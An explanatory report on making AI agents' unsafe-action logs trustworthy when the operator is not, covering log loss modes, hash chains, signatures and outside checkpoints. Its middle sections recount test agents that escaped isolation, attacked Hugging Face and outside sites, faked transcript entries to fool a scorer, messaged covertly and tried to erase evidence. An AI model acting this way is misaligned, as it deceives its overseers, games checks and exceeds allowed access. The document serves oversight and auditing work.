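# Reporting unsafe AI actions when the operator is not trusted: signed logs, outside records and attestation

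## What is an unsafe-action log, and who could falsify it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages. An *unsafe action* is one that breaks a safety rule set by the agent's makers or users, such as deleting data it had no permission to touch or sending a confidential file to a stranger, even if no harm follows. An *unsafe-action log* is the record people use to count and report these actions. Regulators, customers and outside evaluators all want that count.

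The company that runs the agent, called the *operator*, usually keeps the log as well. It controls the machines on which the agent runs, so it could falsify the log. It also has a motive to do so, because a high count of unsafe actions may cost it sales or bring in a regulator.

### From the action to the published count

For example, an agent might handle a company's documents under the rule that no file leaves the company unless a person has approved it. To email a file, the model produces text that requests the email tool and names a recipient and an attachment. Whoever runs the model controls this step, and that may be the operator or a separate provider that sells access to the model. The text then goes to the *harness*, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. The harness either rejects the request or passes it to the email tool, which sends the message. The harness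 and the tool both run on the *runtime*, the machine and software on which the agent executes, and the operator controls the runtime. The operator no longer controls the message once it is sent. The recipient's mail server accepts it, and the recipient has the file.

Writing the log entry is a separate event, and the harness normally does it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the runtime. It found none. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only an append-only log that the runtime itself writes. A model from another vendor repeated the check and also found none.

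Those entries are often easy to change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what an agent ought to log, including tool calls, permission checks, use of credentials and network requests, and notes that most agents write to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Even a true entry can lack the detail needed to judge the action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points to a draft internet standard of September 2026 whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. An entry that met this minimum could record that the agent sent an email but not to whom, so nobody could tell from it whether the agent had broken the company's rule.

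Next, a person or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) reads the entries and marks some of them unsafe. The operator picks the classifier and writes the rule it applies. The operator also decides which runs count as valid and which machines to collect logs from. Someone then adds up the labels from those runs, and the operator publishes the total.

Only two points on this path can lie outside the operator's control: the model call, if another company serves the model, and the effect, if it occurs on somebody else's system. Current guidance does little to change that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging, that deployers configure and protect it, and that, where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software keep the agents' records coherent. These duties are sensible,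 but all fall on the side whose conduct the log records.

### Seven unsafe actions and a count of one

Suppose the agent sends out seven files without approval in one quarter, six in deployment and one in a test before release, and the operator publishes a count of one. The agent itself, an intruder who has taken over the runtime, or the operator could have caused the shortfall. The six missing actions dropped out of the count at different places.

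| Name | What became of the action | Who could bring this about |
|---|---|---|
| Reported action | The harness recorded it, a reviewer labelled it unsafe, and the operator counted it | |
| Unwritten action | No entry ever existed | Agent, intruder or operator; also a software fault |
| Deleted action | A true entry existed, and someone removed it a week later | Intruder or operator; the agent, if the log lies within its reach |
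| False entry | At the moment of the action, the entry described something harmless | Agent, intruder or operator |
| Mislabelled action | The entry is true, and the reviewer marked it safe | Operator; agent or intruder, by misleading the reviewer |
| Discarded run | The operator threw out the whole test run as invalid | Operator; the agent, by crashing the run |
| Unconnected machine | The action took place on a machine whose log never reached the collection | Operator; agent or intruder, by moving the work elsewhere |

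Some of these losses happen without anyone tampering with the log. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that the harness rejected, the harness refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set. The refused calls never ran, so these gaps hid only attempted actions.

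Other faults can lose the record of a completed action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that simultaneous writes to one log silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for the Inspect evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists fixes for similar faults in October 2026. Agent commands could bypass transcript recording, and a logged model input could change when the agent later edited a message. A truncated log could also read as empty, so anyone counting unsafe actions could not distinguish it from a log that recorded none.

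An operator with a suspiciously low count can therefore blame the software, and may well be telling the truth, so a gap in the log is weak evidence of deliberate falsification.

### Hashes, signatures and what they rest on

Almost every proposal for trustworthy logs uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Someone who recorded a log's hash can therefore check later whether the log has changed. A *digital signature* is a string that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that file.

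Both protect *integrity*, meaning that a record has not changed since it was written, but not *completeness*, meaning that every relevant event was recorded. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. Zhao explains that their standards separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (no event is missing). Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three outgoing emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account.

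Of the six missing actions in the example, only the deleted action is a failure of integrity. The unwritten action and the unconnected machine are failures of completeness. The false entry fits neither category well, because the log has an entry for that moment and nobody has changed it since, but the entry is untrue. Dai and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They gave a harness a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, although they had made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 and invent a sentence in the other 14.

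In the cases of the mislabelled action and the discarded run, the published count can be wrong even if the original log is intact, complete and true. Protecting the log entries alone would not have prevented this.

Every guarantee of this kind also depends on hardware and software that the reader has to trust, which engineers call its *trusted computing base*. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee fails if the component fails, not that the component deserves trust. For the signature on an ordinary agent's log, the base includes the harness, the operating system, the place where the secret key is stored and, in effect, everyone with administrator rights on the machine. To believe the published count, a reader must also trust the classifier, the list of valid runs and the inventory of machines. Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, can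 reduce the amount of runtime software that the reader has to trust.

### The agent, the intruder and the operator

**The agent** starts with the least power. It has the tools that the harness gives it, plus whatever those tools let it break into. The best evidence of how far an agent can get this way comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Agents broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of those runs and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

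Many of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat and wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Some found a way to display one command in the transcript while running another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain clear evidence of this. In the example's terms, the displayed commands are false entries. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but METR says that its classifiers missed some known cases and that more elaborate ones would be harder to spot.

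The steps that set up the deception stayed visible in the transcript. Agents could edit or delete log files inside their own containers (the sealed-off environments in which they ran), but the real transcripts did not come from those files. METR examined the period up to 13 July and saw no agent alter a real transcript after it was recorded. It could not rule out that an agent did so later, because OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise more of its infrastructure.

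An agent that gains administrator rights is, in practice, an intruder. Whoever controls the runtime can delete the log entries stored there and replace the harness. If the signing key is on the same machine, they can also sign false entries that pass verification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker who compromises an agent erases the evidence of the compromise. It reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

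An intruder cannot reach copies that left the machine before the break-in, unless the intruder also compromises the system that stores them. An intruder who controls the runtime still has no say in which runs count as valid or in the text of the published report. The operator also normally wants to catch an intruder. A second machine run by the operator, with append-only storage, is therefore a reasonable defence against an intruder, but it gives no protection against the operator.

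**The operator** can produce all six losses, and the easiest ones involve no forgery. It can define "invalid run" broadly, word the safety rule narrowly, or never connect a machine to the log. Zhao's formal model allows the audited party to omit actions but not to invent them, which fits a party that wants a low count of unsafe actions. But the same party would benefit from inventing approvals, so Zhao gives no weight to approvals that only the audited party recorded.

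The operator cannot change a record that someone else holds. It cannot forge another party's signature without that party's key, and it cannot take back a *checkpoint* (a short signed summary of a log's contents at one moment) once an outsider holds it. It also cannot rewrite the model provider's files. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched, byte for byte, the ledger they had kept outside the harness. This works as a check on the operator only if the operator and provider are different companies, because a laboratory that tests its own model on its own machines holds both copies.

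### Logs of tests and logs of deployed agents

*Evaluation telemetry* is the data that an operator records during a test, including inputs, settings, actions and verdicts. The main difference from a deployment log is that the operator chooses the runs, picking the tasks and the number of attempts and deciding which attempts to repeat. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the logging section of the Inspect documentation, shows how ordinary this control is. Inspect writes its logs to a folder that the evaluator selects. It marks a failed run as an error, and the documentation advises users to check that status before they analyse anything. A retry creates a new log beside the old one, though a cleanup option for sets of evaluations can remove older interrupted logs.

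All of this has a good reason, since a dropped network connection does spoil a run. But the discarded run in the example could be excluded in the same way, and so could a run that the agent itself crashed. METR did see agents crash their own runs, apparently as a side effect of risky experiments.

Inspect also lets an evaluator change a score afterwards, and its editing function keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. This helps honest reviewers keep track of changes, but it would not stop an operator from falsifying a score, because the history is in the same file as the score and the library has general functions to load, change and save a log.

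In deployment, users decide what the agent works on, and the operator cannot rerun a session that went wrong. But the operator still decides which machines send records to the log and how much detail to keep. It also has a legitimate reason to keep less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a complete log may contain the whole task and personal data the agent retrieved, which makes the log worth stealing. That reason does not apply to a test on invented data.

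The other large difference is who sees the effects. When a deployed agent emails a file to a stranger, the stranger has the file, and at least one mail server outside the company probably has a record of the delivery. In a test, the mail server is often a dummy that is deleted when the run ends. If the operator discards that run, no outside record remains, except perhaps the model calls held by a separate model provider.

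The July test was an unintended exception. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models under internal evaluation gained internet access and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud computing provider Modal Labs. Because the models attacked a real service, there was a second account of the events to compare with OpenAI's, which a test that stays inside its sandbox does not produce. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face to 13 July, Hugging Face gave the same date for cutting off access, and METR's reading of the transcripts agreed with both.

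Labels can also differ between the two settings. The models in the July test ran under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, a customer-facing system could label an action unsafe while a test left the same action unlabeled, even with identical entries in both logs.

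## Why and how have unsafe AI actions gone unreported or been misrecorded?

An operator that finds an unsafe action in its own log can report it or keep quiet. Considering only money, keeping quiet pays when

C > p × F

Here C is the cost that silence avoids, p is the chance of discovery, and F is what the operator loses if it is discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that a report would cost the operator 2 million dollars in lost contracts and discovery of a cover-up would cost it 10 million. Silence then costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss from silence is 1 million dollars, half the cost of reporting. At 30% it is 3 million, and an operator that cares only about money should report.

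C is smaller than it first looks because it includes only the consequences that an operator avoids by staying silent. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the Hugging Face attack. A careful company would have to do that even if nobody outside had heard of the attack, so C includes lost customers and new attention from regulators but not the lost work. F is larger than any fine alone because it also includes the consequences the operator had hoped to avoid, which now arrive late, and the damage from having hidden something.

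The chance of discovery probably varies most from case to case. It is low for a sealed test, which usually leaves no outside record, and much higher for an attack on another company, which has a reason to read its own logs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that p is 2% for the sealed test and 60% for the attack. If C is still 2 million dollars, F has to exceed 100 million before the operator can expect to lose money by staying silent about the sealed test, but only about 3.3 million for the attack. For sealed tests, giving an outsider some record of the run could therefore do more to discourage silence than a realistic increase in the fine.

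The inequality assumes that the operator knows about the action, but an operator that never searches its logs knows of nothing to conceal. Not looking may even be better for the operator, since a company that can truthfully say it didn't know will probably lose less if the action is discovered than one that hid it. The inequality also covers only the operator's motive. An agent can falsify a record for its own reasons, against the operator's wishes.

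### False entries in the July transcripts

Agents falsified transcripts during the July attack. METR found at least 96 falsified transcripts among some 1,300, or about 7%. In one small test, a command that should have printed the word REAL appears to have returned SPOOFTEST. METR also looked for agents that had falsified many calls in pursuit of some further goal, and found none.

METR thinks its figure of at least 20% for agents interested in tampering is too low, because the classifier behind it seems to have applied a narrow definition. Some earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scoring, were around 50%.

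By the end of 9 July, at least 30 of the agents had altered output in their transcripts, though they could only add false text in front of the real output. On 11 July, agents managed to suppress the real output, and a few hours later they managed to record one command while running another. At least a dozen agents worked on the problem, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results.

The agents meant to deceive an automated scorer. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had exploited one specified flaw in the target program. ExploitGym's makers estimate that the specified flaw can't be exploited in about 30 to 40% of the targets. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that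 way, so they looked for a way to make the transcript show a legitimate capture. As METR understands it, OpenAI did not run that check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

The false entries do not seem to have been meant for human readers. METR searched for attempts to deceive people and found only a few weak examples, such as a malicious change to Hugging Face's code that an agent submitted under a harmless description. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which is in the same transcripts, and some of them noted there that a test had worked. That must have made the false entries easier to recognise.

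This is only partly reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI planned more monitoring of its agents' reasoning, and an agent that expects an automated monitor to read its record has much the same reason to falsify it as these agents had.

METR also nearly missed the falsification. Its first search for deceptive behaviour did not find it, and the investigators discovered it only on their third visit to OpenAI's offices, while following up an earlier search. They then built a search specifically for tampering, but it still missed some known cases, including false entries by the agent that had started the other agents' main message board.

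These searches relied on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it summarised the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not say explicitly that the change was malicious and the description dishonest. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

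### How METR checked for missing transcripts

METR also had to check whether its set of transcripts was complete. On its first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion.

METR could compare the transcripts with a second record. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to leave messages in Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages. OpenAI gave METR a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent, or a script that an agent had left running, must have written each message, so METR could draw messages at random and look for their authors among the transcripts.

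In the first attempt, METR drew 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then drew 2,000 messages, kept the roughly 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, this result implied that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

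Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI picked flattering transcripts. OpenAI confirmed the shortfall itself and collected a larger set. But the gap had serious consequences, because METR did not learn that agents had successfully falsified tool calls until the visit when it had the larger set.

For that third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, for the two models involved, that mentioned the message board's location. This gave 1,196 transcripts, bringing METR's total to about 1,300. METR then drew 100 messages from the same week, excluding files, and told an AI agent to search for the exact action that had written each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages. For six others it identified only the likely author or, where a script had sent the message, the script's author, and for the remaining message it found no author.

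METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because some transcripts are incomplete. Some break off early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container reset, which also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. One agent reasoned about seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets removed from the transcripts 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

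Several agents tried to trigger such a reset to wipe evidence that they had seen the calculated flag. METR saw no sign that any of them succeeded by 13 July. But a successful attempt would have erased some of its own traces, so METR's confidence rests partly on the many failures that agents reported to one another on the board.

The tracing exercise starts from the message board, so it misses any agent that misbehaved without posting there. Agents also communicated by other routes, including outside services, although METR's searches suggest that these carried a small minority of the traffic.

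A more basic limit is that both records came from OpenAI. METR could ask for data but not fetch it from OpenAI's systems. Comparing the two records could expose a careless selection of transcripts, as it did in August, but not an operator's removal of both an agent's transcript and that agent's messages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary.

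METR could not rule out subtler falsification or later edits to the transcripts. It also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board on 19 July, because OpenAI copied the board for METR only the next day. METR thinks it is unlikely to have missed large-scale falsification, because it would expect to have seen cases of intermediate severity as well.

The record of the period before the attack is even thinner. On 6 July OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh installation, which wiped an earlier message board from the running system. METR saw one transcript from before that date. OpenAI attested that no critical step occurred in the gap. It also says in its technical report that it preserved the old installation's storage, so the material may still exist for someone else to check.

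### When operators knew and when others found out

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

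An unrelated alarm led the companies to connect the two incidents. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Each company held part of the evidence, and they could match the incidents once they compared their findings.

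Fortunately, the alarm went off before agents read 956 stored secrets, less than three hours later. Axios also reported that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. An intruder with those credentials might have been able to interfere with later alarms.

OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the system. OpenAI shut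 that installation down and, on 6 July, told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time of the shutdown, or how much the agents' communication mattered. But the same report says responders identified the board on 27 June. If both statements are accurate, the on-call staff had the information for nine days without it reaching those leaders. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says without qualification that OpenAI knew in late May, which is true of one team. Different parts of the company learned at different times, so the third column of the table below is harder to fill in than it looks.

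| Incident | Who noticed | When the operator knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Warning signs from late May; link to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent reaches non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal | Not established | Not established | Australia's prime minister spoke about it publicly in September |
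| OpenAI agents affect other outside websites and services | OpenAI's review; outside investigators for some sites | During a review that followed the July attack | OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations by 26 September |
| Three Anthropic test breaches | Anthropic, by scanning transcripts | During the scan | Summer 2026 |
| Fourth Anthropic test breach, January | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | August | Later announcement by Anthropic |
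| Meta model breaches another company during a test by Irregular | Not established | Not established | August, when Meta confirmed a press report |
| Google model reaches real systems during testing | Not established | Not established | Google has acknowledged it; date not established |

Tom's Hardware said OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, which fits the time between 11 July and OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face privately a day before that statement.

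The Australian case is harder to date. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*, a Bulgarian article relaying the BBC, places the prime minister's statement a few days before OpenAI's 25 September announcement about other affected organisations. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) adds that an agent wrote files to an internal government server and that Australia has opened a forensic investigation. Investigators should be able to date the access from the server's records, but they will have more trouble establishing when OpenAI first knew about it.

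Nobody reported Anthropic's fourth incident at first, although the company held the transcript. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. One of them recorded an incident in January, during a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The transcript went unexamined for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because it was gathering material for an outside organisation.

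Meta's case became public in August, when the news outlet The Information reported that a Meta model had breached another company's systems during a security test. Meta confirmed the report. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta said that Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, had misconfigured it and mistakenly given the model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service and changed the affected company's internal systems. Meta has not named that company or explained what changed. Google traced its incident to a similar configuration error.

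### What OpenAI's wider review has turned up

The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review its agents' other activity, and the list of affected organisations is still growing. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and will take months. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had notified dozens of organisations, then raised the figure to more than 100. OpenAI said some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, and others had altered public wiki pages to leave messages for one another.

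The agents reached the websites of organisations including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to 24 Chasa. OpenAI said the information on the government sites was public, although some data from the Commission later appeared on another website. The review also found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but OpenAI still called the transfers inappropriate.

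ITPro reports that six independent investigators helped Reuters identify ten further websites on which the agents had left messages, including a chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. Because the messages were on other people's websites, anyone who knew what to look for could find them without seeing OpenAI's logs. So the value of p in the inequality is much higher for this kind of action than for a sealed test.

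Much of this activity was minor, and it is unclear whether a company should report all of it. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases in order of severity and effect on third parties, with spam-like activity at the lower end. It also said the field has no clear standard yet for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and deployment. That seems fair, but until there is a standard, the operator decides what counts as serious.

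The published totals count different things. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations it has notified. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (17 November 2026) reports that California, in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and missed warnings beforehand. A court would still have to test those allegations. Even if all three numbers are accurate, nobody can convert one into another. One agent might affect ten organisations, or produce hundreds of alerts while affecting none, so an operator could publish whichever total looks best without stating anything false.

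### Delay does not prove intent to conceal

None of the delays in the table proves that anyone meant to hide anything. An operator may be late because it did not know, its staff misjudged the evidence, it was still checking, or it decided to keep quiet. Outsiders cannot tell which from the dates alone.

The length of OpenAI's delay depends on the starting date. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face, and it told the public a day later. Counted from then, the disclosure was too quick to call concealment. The delay was 23 days counted from the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks counted from late May. But the break-in had not yet happened on either of those earlier dates, so OpenAI could only have disclosed that agents in its tests were getting around their restrictions. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

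There was already an incident to report to Hugging Face in May. On 26 May, agents in a training run used exposed user credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform and run an unauthorised relay to the internet there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. It is unclear when anyone at the company first noticed the incident, and without that date it cannot be treated as evidence of concealment.

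OpenAI told JFrog about the problem within a day or so of finding it, which is mild evidence of good faith. But the flaw was in someone else's software, so reporting it did OpenAI little harm, and C in the inequality was close to zero. The notice is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a problem that embarrassed OpenAI itself.

Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that similar incidents had happened earlier without public disclosure, 24 Chasa reports. He may well be right, and Anthropic's January incident fits his description. But Anthropic published that incident itself after finding it, and the known facts suggest a poor search more than a decision to stay silent.

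Showing intent would require evidence of what particular people understood and decided, such as a message from someone who recognised an incident and chose not to tell those affected. METR did not look for such evidence because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside the scope the two had agreed on. A better log of agent actions would not provide it, because it would record what the agents did, not how staff interpreted it. A dated warning from an outsider would help more, because an operator that had received one could no longer claim ignorance.

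## What do signatures, hash chains and outside log keepers prove?

A dated warning from an outsider is good evidence because the operator cannot change it. Cryptographic logs apply the same idea to every entry. The operator signs each entry, links it to the one before, and gives an outsider a short summary of the whole log. Signing and linking protect the log against most other people but do little against an operator that holds the signing key, so the outsider's summary is needed to constrain the operator.

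### The fields of a signed record

Suppose the operator is running pre-release tests on the agent that emails files. In run 212, the agent emails a contract to a stranger without approval. A record that a reader could check later would contain the following fields.

| Field | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 212, counting every run, including failed ones | Dropping a run without leaving a gap |
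| Model and harness versions | Hashes of the model file and the harness code | Presenting one version's results as another's |
| Test-set digest | Hash of the file of tasks | Swapping hard tasks for easy ones afterwards |
| Settings | Email tool on, guardrails off, limit of 50 steps | Passing off a run with extra safeguards as an ordinary one |
| Action with its arguments | Send email, recipient's address, hash of the attachment | Reducing the entry to "sent an email", which nobody can judge |
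| Safety label and labeller version | Unsafe; classifier 3.1, rule text 7 | Changing the label later, or switching to a more lenient classifier unnoticed |
| Counter | Third entry of the run | Removing an entry from the middle |
| Time | 14:02:07 on 3 June | Moving the action to another date, if an outsider confirms the time |
| Previous hash | Hash of the second entry | Changing, removing or reordering earlier entries |
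| Signature | Made with the operator's key over all the other fields | Forgery by anyone without the key, and later denial by the operator |

A reviewer may label the action days after it happened. The operator should then write a new entry containing the label and the hash of the action's entry, because changing the original entry would invalidate its signature. If a second reviewer overturns the label, the operator should record that in a third entry, so that an auditor can see the whole sequence. An auditor can also run the named classifier again if the operator has kept that version.

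Two programs must turn the same record into the same bytes, or an unaltered log will fail the check. This is difficult because programs order fields and write decimal numbers differently. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format, prescribes one way of writing JSON, a common text format for data. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) chose a binary format for their logging system because JSON leaves too many of these details open.

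The arguments may include personal data. A log can hold a hash of them while the originals stay elsewhere, but a plain hash of an email address protects very little, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and compare. Adding a long random value to the address before hashing it prevents this, as long as that value stays with the originals.

### A chain of four entries

Suppose run 212 produced four entries:

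- e₁: the run starts
- e₂: the agent opens the contract
- e₃: the agent emails the contract to a stranger
- e₄: the run ends

The harness computes a hash for each entry from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Then h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) and h₄ = H(h₃, e₄). The harness stores the previous hash with each entry, so it stores h₃ with e₄.

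Suppose someone now deletes e₃. A reader who checks the remaining entries can recompute h₁ and h₂, but then finds that e₄ carries h₃ even though the last hash before it is h₂. The counter also jumps from 2 to 4. Editing e₃ or swapping e₂ and e₃ would also cause a hash mismatch.

Deleting e₄ causes no mismatch, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and the chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the last entry. A closing entry that states the number of entries helps, because a log without one is visibly unfinished. But a crashed run also leaves an unfinished log, and agents sometimes crash their own runs.

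The chain does not stop the holder of the signing key from rewriting the log. After deleting e₃, the operator can renumber e₄ as the third entry, store h₂ with it, sign it again and compute a new final hash. Every check then passes. This takes little computation. The prototype in Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* handled 1,750 signed entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, rebuilding a log of a million entries takes less than ten minutes.

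An outsider who holds a copy of h₄ can detect the deletion. Suppose that before the deletion the operator had sent the outsider a signed checkpoint with the run number, the number of entries and h₄. The rebuilt log has three entries and a different final hash, and the operator has no practical way to find other entries that lead to h₄. The outsider stores only a few hundred bytes and learns nothing about what the agent did. If the operator also signed the rebuilt log, the outsider can prove the falsification to anyone.

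A checkpoint covers only what came before it. An operator that sends one every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

Checkpoints can also help with discarded runs if the operator sends one at the start of each run. If the outsider receives the opening entry of run 212 before the agent starts, the operator has registered the run without knowing how it will turn out. The operator can still declare the run invalid later, but it has to do so openly because the outsider knows that run 212 began. The outsider would still not see a run that the operator never registered.

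### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder is in a weaker position than the operator because the intruder arrives after logging has begun. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that prevents an intruder from reading entries made before the break-in, or from changing or destroying them without detection. Cryptographers call such methods *forward-secure*. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the same idea to access logs, in a paper whose first version dates from 1998.

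Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of their paper, set out the steps. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it uses the current key to compute a *message authentication code*, a tag that only a holder of the same key can make or check. The tag covers the hash chain up to that entry. The machine then replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one:

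Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

The trusted machine has kept A₀, so it can compute any later key and check every tag.

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after entry 500 and finds the current key, A₅₀₁. The intruder can forge entries from 501 onwards, but cannot run the hash function backwards to get A₅₀₀, and so cannot make a valid tag for an altered version of any earlier entry. Schneier and Kelsey note that no method can protect entries written after the intruder takes control, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing deletion takes a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

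Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two gaps in the scheme. One is that an intruder can delete the latest entries, say 480 to 500, which are the most likely to show the break-in. Without the key A₄₈₀, the intruder cannot add valid entries to the shortened log, but it does not need to. The trusted machine has no entry count to check the log against, and a shortened log looks the same as a log from a quiet machine.

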